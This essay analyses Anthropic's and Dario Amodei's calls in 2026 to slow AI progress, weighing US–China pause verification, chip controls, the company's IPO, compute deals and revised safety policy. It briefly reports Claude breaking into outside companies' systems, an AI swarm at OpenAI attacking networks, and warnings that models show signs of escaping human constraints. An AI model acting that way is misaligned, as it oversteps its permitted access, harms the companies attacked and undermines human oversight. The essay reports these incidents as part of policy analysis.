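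Larger hidden clusters are the main worry. More than a million restricted chips may have been smuggled into China. If inspectors missed 10,000 of them, around 1%, the owners could break the limit in about three days. Overtaking everyone else would be much harder. The same chips would need eight years for a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, fifty times as many as GPT-4's. By Amodei's standard, cheating on that scale would not be catastrophic at first.

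The risk from hidden chips would grow each year. If training methods kept improving fourfold a year, then after two years the hidden chips could match the result of that eight-year run in about six months. Plan S therefore also bans research that leads to such improvements. This ban is the hardest part to verify, because a few dozen researchers with a modest number of chips are much harder to spot than a data centre. Plan S relies on national laws and several kinds of checking at once. A pause of one or two years, which is all Amodei was discussing, could tolerate more gaps in verification than a treaty meant to last for decades.

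China would need to inspect American companies too. Amodei writes mostly about the danger that China would cheat, but the country that is behind has at least as much to fear from a secret training run by the country that is ahead. Even if the evaluators embedded at Anthropic satisfied the American public, they would hardly satisfy Beijing. It would want its own inspectors, or monitoring equipment that both governments trusted, in buildings that hold some of America's most valuable secrets.

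Most of this preparation can begin before anyone agrees to stop. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare verification measures. It also wants national AI institutes to jointly develop the technical means. This would address Mowshowitz's January complaint that the capacity to slow down is missing, and it is useful whether the chance of a deal is 3% or 30%.

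### Evidence that China might cooperate

The dialogue came out of Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in late September, less than two weeks after China's foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering. Axios reported that the two governments had agreed to hold talks on superintelligence and set up a hotline for AI incidents. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei applauded the White House for establishing the hotline. If a swarm like the one at OpenAI attacked Chinese networks, American officials could use the hotline to explain that they had not ordered the attack. That could prevent an accidental war, but the hotline doesn't slow AI research in either country.

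Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details, while according to the Chinese account the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put that into a written statement (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026), and negotiators can't verify an agreement without written terms.

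More surprising evidence came in November from the Party's theory journal, Qiushi. Its essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Officials read Qiushi to learn what the leadership thinks, so the essay matters more than an academic's opinion would. It fits Amodei's prediction that the Party might restrain AI in its own interest, and it weakens his suggestion that Chinese projects would run risks that American ones avoid.

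China's economic planning agency also said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a ‘safety valve’* (November 2026). If "whole life cycle" includes training and internal use, the standards could in principle cover the dangerous part of AI research, which the American government does not yet regulate. Their effect would depend largely on whether officials enforced them against China's leading companies.

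All this suggests that Chinese leaders take the danger more seriously than Amodei assumed in January, but none of it is an offer to slow down. A government can believe that superintelligence threatens humanity and still decide that building it first is safer. Amodei fears that China reasons roughly this way, and China could say the same about him.

American support for a pause is just as uncertain. When a reporter asked Trump about the September essay, he said the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins". A month earlier, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had argued that delaying American releases by even a month could add significant risk to American leadership. Amodei's estimate of "very low" refers to China, but a global pause would also need the American president's support, and by early December Trump had backed nothing stronger than unspecified guardrails.

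### Whether chip controls help or hinder a deal

In his November essay, Amodei proposed pursuing coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Several American writers think the controls make coordination more likely. Noah Smith, in his newsletter Noahpinion, thinks China is much more likely to cooperate on safety if American AI is comfortably ahead. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which presents the Institute for Progress report, likewise says that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations.

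A country that expects to fall further behind has a reason to accept a freeze. If China thought controls would stretch the American lead from 6 months to 18 over the next two years, stopping now would keep it from falling another 12 months behind. But the same forecast makes a freeze less attractive to the United States, which would be giving up those 12 months. Effective controls therefore help secure a deal only if American leaders fear their own AI enough to give up an advantage they expect to gain.

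Controls are also useless in bargaining if nobody will ever agree to lift them. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He would use the threat of throttling Chinese AI to get a mutual slowdown, so that China gains something by agreeing. This is more promising than Amodei's version, because "holding the line" means China faces the same restrictions whether or not it cooperates. In 2024 Amodei wanted to offer rivals a share of AI's benefits. He could propose a similar offer here, with China getting more chips as it gives inspectors more access.

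The opposite case is partly about trust. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told reporters that Beijing finds it ironic that Washington demands collaboration while denying China the compute needed for it. The Cairo Review adds that many American policymakers treat the contest as zero-sum because they believe whoever reaches artificial general intelligence first will use it for strategic gain. Chinese officials who accept that account of American aims will suspect that any proposed pause is a trick to lock in the American lead, and Amodei's repeated promise to widen that lead gives them evidence for this suspicion.

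The events of 2026 don't support the strongest form of this argument, that controls make cooperation impossible. China agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel while most of the controls were in force, and Xi met Trump again while Congress was trying to tighten them. Both steps required China to give up very little, though, and Washington had meanwhile moved to permit H200 sales. A freeze would require China to give up far more, so resentment of the controls might well prevent one even though it didn't prevent the incident channel.

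Chip controls also affect verification, which neither side of the debate says much about. They leave inspectors fewer chips to count in China, but they push Chinese companies towards smuggled chips, whose locations nobody has recorded, and towards chips from Chinese factories that foreigners can't monitor. Legally sold chips that report their location would be easier to inspect, but selling them would strengthen China in the meantime. If Amodei is right that a deal is very unlikely, denying the chips is the safer choice. The more seriously he means "we should try", the more he needs to say which restrictions he would give up and what China would have to let inspectors see in return.

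## How Anthropic's own scaling compares with its chief executive's words

Amodei would accept a Chinese promise to slow down only if inspectors could verify that Chinese laboratories were keeping it. Outsiders can similarly compare his words with Anthropic's actions. During 2026, while he asked for more time, the company released its most capable models, took on enormous compute costs and sold its shares to the public.

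### A year of growth

Anthropic's revenue was $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in Augment's market commentary *Anthropic's S-1*. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, three and a half times as much, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document that companies file before selling shares to the American public. Quarterly growth had slowed to 45%, a rate that would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

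The company also secured a lot of compute. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of new capacity, with Google and the chipmaker Broadcom for another five, and with Elon Musk's SpaceX to use its data centres. Ten gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. The SpaceX contract costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* counted more than $180 billion of compute commitments in the company's announcements. After the full filing in October, Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Part of that increase probably reflects fuller disclosure rather than new contracts.

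Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted draft papers for a stock market listing, and it filed them publicly on 26 October. On 19 November it offered 980 million shares at $83 each. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the shares closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. The offering raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), more than any company had raised in a first sale of shares. Anthropic's valuation had been $965 billion around the time of the June filing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*.

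Anthropic released new models throughout this period. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 9 June, it called Fable 5 more capable than any model it had made generally available and said that better ones would arrive in the coming months. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, 58 days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down. It writes up to 30% faster than its predecessor and costs a fifth less than Fable 5 did in June. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing and took 30 hours to write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

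| 2026 | What Amodei or Anthropic said | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | Amodei wishes powerful AI were five to ten years away | Takes in $4.8 billion in the quarter |
| June | Anthropic says an effective slowdown would probably be good, and Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models | Submits draft listing papers and releases Claude Fable 5 |
| July to September | Amodei signs the employees' letter, then writes that the industry must slow down | Takes in $16.8 billion in the quarter and promises to admit outside evaluators |
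| October | Amodei says he is proud of Anthropic's record | Files its listing papers publicly, with compute commitments of roughly $800 billion |
| November | Amodei proposes a legal speed limit on self-improvement | Releases Claude Fable 5.2, lists its shares, then adopts a 14-day wait and delays its next pretraining run |

None of this breaks a promise in the September essay. Amodei asked companies to improve their models more slowly, and didn't ask them to stop releasing models or to sell less. A price cut brings in customers without making a model more capable. It is fairer to judge Anthropic by whether its models improved more slowly after he began to worry about the pace, and there is outside evidence on that.

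### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

Between August and October, a small team from METR, the testing organisation that Amodei had named as a suitable evaluator, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team studied performance data on released and unreleased models, compute and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

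The company was speeding up at about the time its chief executive called for a slowdown. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the low end is hardly an acceleration. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to speed up than the rest of research.

METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details "could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is consistent with wanting a slower race, since publishing better methods would speed up everyone, but it is equally consistent with protecting a commercial lead. If embedded evaluators are to verify a slowdown between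 companies, as Amodei hopes, rivals will have to trust the evaluators' conclusions without seeing the evidence.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Six weeks before Anthropic filed its listing papers, Amodei wrote that companies should pursue self-improvement by AI "very carefully, if at all". In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Apart from embedded evaluators, it commits to pacing only if the whole industry does the same.

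Some of the wording comes from securities law. Companies list everything that might hurt the business because investors can sue over a danger they weren't told about, so a warning about falling behind is to be expected. For the same reason, the prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*). Mowshowitz still thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Even on a generous reading, "if at all" doesn't describe a company whose core plan is self-improvement, though "very carefully" can.

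The compute contracts also put a different kind of pressure on Anthropic. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company owes fixed sums for years, while its customers can leave at any time. If a late model sent a tenth of its business to OpenAI, Anthropic would lose $6.7 billion a year in revenue at the third-quarter rate, and its chip payments would stay the same. It had $131 billion on hand even before the listing, so it could absorb that loss for a while, but a delay of a year or two would be harder to absorb if its competitors carried on.

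Shareholders have little formal power to make Anthropic hurry. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, held by a firm whose only initial members are Amodei, his sister Daniela and the five other co-founders. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, chooses a majority of the directors. The directors must also weigh the company's public purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Investors can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and pay staff in stock, but they can't outvote the founders, so racing would be the founders' choice.

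### The promise to pause, and its removal

Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its models were about to outgrow its safeguards, until the safeguards caught up. It made this commitment in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy was modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and each of its AI safety levels matched a set of dangerous abilities with the safeguards that a model with those abilities would need. Amodei had declined to sign the pause letter six months earlier, but this policy committed his own company to a conditional pause regardless of what anyone else did.

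The third version, from 2026, removed that condition. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists criticisms from Nathan Calvin of Encode, who says this version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company can't give enough assurance about the risk. Calvin also objects to the "frontier compliance framework", which Anthropic wrote to supplement the policy. He says it is weaker and has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally, where recursive self-improvement would take place.

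Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility, the same reason he gave in June for opposing fixed requirements. Flexibility is a good reason to rewrite a list of tests but a poor one to give up the promise to stop, because a company can change how it measures danger and still commit to halting when the danger is too great. His general argument about unilateral pauses better explains dropping the promise. If stopping alone only lets someone less careful take the lead, the 2023 promise was a mistake, and the company corrected it before it could do much harm.

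The timing still looks bad. The promise was easy to make in 2023, when no model came near the dangerous levels, and Anthropic dropped it in the year when that began to change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but says they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If a binding pause had been attached to that threshold, Anthropic would have had to decide whether to halt its most valuable work because an outside reviewer called a crossing "plausible".

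The burden of proof has moved too. Under the 2023 policy, the company would stop unless it had adequate safeguards. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which is much harder to establish. The 14-day wait brings back a small unilateral limit, though Anthropic calls it an experiment.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In early September 2026, days before Amodei's essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over fears about AI. "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all," he wrote in a post that drew more than 115 million views. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had worked there for only four months and left two months before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

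Coxon's evidence about Anthropic is more mixed than the reaction suggested. He told Mills he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that it would, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing their models. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help justify pushing ahead. After four months he may not have seen much of how the company makes its largest decisions, but he was well placed to notice which arguments his colleagues used.

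Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, then replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. This is stronger evidence than the resignation because Hubinger stayed, knows the research and had no grievance to air. His reply is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's confidence that the right choices can make the risks very small, unless Amodei expects a plan to emerge in the time that pacing would gain.

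Amodei was less direct when Anderson Cooper asked him in a September television interview whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Instead of answering, he said that Anthropic was not Coxon's main concern, which Coxon almost immediately denied. This account comes from *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), a post by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, a severe critic of the company. Coxon's remark to Mills gives Amodei some support, but it doesn't answer Cooper's question.

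### The sacrifices Amodei cites

Amodei made his fullest defence in October, in reply to Calvin, who had listed nine things that made him wonder what kind of company Anthropic was. They included the safety policy, the draft bill, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, $500 billion in compute deals, heavy spending on AI to speed up AI research, and the fact that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Calvin also listed a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that Claude's break-ins at outside companies were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic's own assessment had judged the behaviour misaligned, and the company later retreated from the letter.

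Amodei answered that the items about chips, compute and research were ordinary business that predated his call for pacing. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the bill better. He also gave nine examples of his own from the past year that he said had all been commercially costly. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) picks out two of them: a four-month delay in releasing Mythos and the refusal to serve companies under Chinese control.

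| Choice | Likely cost to Anthropic | Effect on the pace of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Holding Mythos back for four months | Sales and part of its commercial lead | Delayed customers, but not necessarily research |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | A contract worth up to $200 million, and a blacklisting that it said could endanger billions in revenue | None |
| Turning away Chinese-controlled companies | Sales | May slow some Chinese developers |
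| Strict filters on biology | Customers with harmless questions | None |
| Supporting California's SB 53 and other state laws | Political goodwill | Very little |
| Supporting chip export controls | Goodwill in the industry and the White House | Slows China |
| Publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Political goodwill | Some, if Congress adopted it |
| Long public reports on its models | Staff time and embarrassment | None |
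| Giving 5% in stock to a public benefit fund | About $87 billion at the first day's closing price, if this means 5% of the whole company | None |

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sacrificed a lot in making these choices and doesn't think any of them was a scheme, but says that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced the company to act as it did, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. Mythos may be an example. Selling everyone a tool that could find serious flaws in every major operating system would have invited lawsuits and probably government action, so waiting was also prudent business.

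The list shows that Anthropic sometimes turns down money, but it is much weaker evidence that the company slows down. Most of the nine choices limit who may use Claude or what people know about it, and only the Mythos delay held back a frontier model of its own. Even during such a delay, a developer can keep using the model internally. Calvin's item about spending on AI research is more relevant. Calling that spending ordinary business doesn't settle the matter, because the business in question is self-improvement, which Amodei wants everyone to approach with more care. The spending began before September, which explains the contracts but not why it should continue at the same rate afterwards.

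### Influence from the front

Amodei told Calvin that much of what he criticised follows from the Race to the Top. He wrote that the forces behind it are "hugely more effective" when the company using them is at the frontier. If that is true, Anthropic's influence should have grown with its size, and there are signs that it did. In 2024 California's legislators amended SB 1047 to include several of Anthropic's proposals, but the governor vetoed the bill despite the company's cautious support. A year later Anthropic played a key role in passing SB 53. In September 2026 Altman promised to copy Anthropic's embedded evaluators on the same day Amodei announced them, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

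Anthropic's size didn't stop the Pentagon from replacing it with a more willing supplier. And the company doesn't always use its influence to make rules stricter, as the October draft bill showed. Influence helps a company pursue any goal, so Anthropic's growth can't prove that it races for the sake of safety.

The theory is also too flexible, because either decision about a strong model fits it. Releasing the model gives Anthropic more influence, and withholding it sets an example. A better test is how much lead the company thinks it needs. After the White House accord, according to Calvin, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei granted that the company could have handled this better, and he wrote in his November essay that the Race to the Top still works to some extent from behind. In that case, each month of lead adds some influence and reduces safety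 somewhat. Anthropic should be able to say roughly when the added influence stops being worth the lost safety, but it has never published such an estimate.

### Whether Anthropic speeds up its competitors

The influence argument fails if Anthropic speeds up other developers more than it makes them safer. Amodei concedes that a leading company accelerates the field, and it could do so in several ways.

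The most obvious pressure is competition for customers. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter partly to OpenAI's impressive Astra model and to some users' dislike of Anthropic's own Opus models. Anthropic responded in November with a faster and cheaper product. OpenAI and Google presumably feel the same pressure when Anthropic is ahead. Investors can also see from Anthropic's revenue how much a frontier model can earn, which helps every developer raise money.

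Anthropic pays some of its rivals for computing power. Its contract with SpaceX, which develops its own AI, is worth $15 billion a year, and Google is both a supplier and a competitor. While Claude is using a rival's chips, the rival can't train its own models on them, but once the contract ends it can use the chips again and still has the money.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic does not set the pace for the whole field. It held back its first chatbot in 2022, but OpenAI started the commercial boom by launching ChatGPT that November. METR's estimate of the recent acceleration falls from about 2 times to 1.4 times when its analysts include other companies' models. If Anthropic were speeding up the whole field, one might expect the others to have accelerated about as much. But competitors may need more than a few months to respond, and some of Anthropic's acceleration could have been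 catching up with them.

Nobody has measured Anthropic's total effect on its rivals' speed. If its presence made them work 10% faster over the six years since its founders left OpenAI, they would now be about seven months further on than they would otherwise have been. At 25%, they would be 18 months further on, and Anthropic would already have used up as much time as Amodei hopes to gain by pacing. Better safety practices across the industry could well be worth losing seven months, but they would have to be very much better to be worth losing 18.

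### Commercial interest and the China argument

A harsher explanation is that Anthropic does what is good for its business and uses China to justify it. If so, the company will drop a restraint once it hurts its business, and will prefer rules that have little effect on it. The revised safety policy and the draft bill fit this explanation, as does Anthropic's 14-day wait, since the company wants the law to require at least 60 days.

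The costly choices count against the crudest version, and so do investors' complaints about Amodei. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information, describes complaints that he won't listen even to experienced technology executives. One investor called him more like a religious leader than a chief executive. When a director suggested an advertising campaign about what AI could do for medicine, Amodei refused immediately because he thought the question this time was closer to one of human survival. The company later ran a World Cup advertisement that opened with images including a row of gravestones. People who maximise profits rarely annoy their investors in this way, although a reputation for seriousness may also help sales.

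Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, gives a subtler explanation that doesn't assume hypocrisy. He argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the US government. Someone who sincerely thinks the world is safer with Anthropic in front will see a new contract, a larger data centre and a record share sale as contributions to safety. This account can explain both the Pentagon dispute and the $800 billion in compute, but its weakness is that it could explain almost anything else the company did, including slowing down.

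The China argument can be tested more directly. Anthropic has made some sacrifices for it by turning away Chinese-controlled customers and by supporting export controls after OpenAI, as Mowshowitz notes, stopped doing so. The controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so supporting them isn't purely a sacrifice. But if Anthropic had wanted only an excuse, it could have talked about China and kept the customers.

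Competition with China nevertheless explains little about Anthropic's pace from month to month. Anthropic estimates that the best Chinese models are at least several months behind, so a 30-day delay would not put China ahead. It might put OpenAI or Google ahead, and these are the rivals that matter to a business with fixed bills and customers who can leave. Amodei said at Davos that he and Hassabis could settle the competition between them if China were out of the way, but his actions since then suggest that American competition limits him well before Chinese competition does. Coxon has a point about paranoia for the short delays that Anthropic could make alone, but the worry about China is real for a delay of a year or more, whatever Anthropic's motives are.

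### A race that no company can slow alone

The remaining possibility is that Amodei means what he says. He would like a slower race, thinks Anthropic can't bring one about by itself, and competes in the meantime. A reluctant competitor and an eager one behave alike while the race is on, so model releases and revenue don't reveal which kind a company is. They should differ when somebody offers a way to slow everyone at once, because the reluctant one would push for binding rules, accept inspection early and give up modest advantages to show good faith.

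Since September Amodei has done most of this. He asked for a law restricting the process that his company's prospectus describes as essential, and he did so 11 days after the listing, when he could have kept quiet and enjoyed his new shareholders' approval. Anthropic let evaluators in before anyone required it to, delayed a pretraining run and moved more than 100 people to safety work. These steps don't prove selflessness, because an equal limit on everyone would protect Anthropic's position. But an eager competitor with a fast-growing business would have had little reason to ask for such a limit.

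His record before September is less convincing. In January he called a substantial slowdown untenable instead of saying that Anthropic would join one. That year Anthropic dropped the promise to stop alone from its safety policy, without getting a matching promise from anyone else. The October bill fits his words least. A company that can't slow down alone would try to slow everyone through legislation, but Anthropic wrote a bill that would hardly have slowed anyone. Amodei says he hadn't read it, which clears him of bad faith but suggests that binding rules were not yet a priority for the company as a whole.

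So8res sets a higher standard. Someone who builds superintelligence because others will do it anyway, he argues, must also "do everything in your power to *change the circumstances*". He is unsure whether building it is right under those conditions, but he is sure that Anthropic falls short of that duty. Few companies could meet a standard of "everything", and he gives little weight to the influence a company can lose by making demands. But the standard does show what is missing. Anthropic has told investors that it will pace itself only if the industry does. It could turn that caveat into an offer by publishing the exact slowdown it would accept, which companies would have to match it, and what evidence it would need that they had.

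"Reluctant competitor" therefore best describes Amodei since September, while commercial pressure explains how far he was willing to go alone. The 14-day wait reflects both. If the wait is still 14 days after several more models, and Congress has passed nothing, it will be harder to believe that only other people's choices are holding him back.
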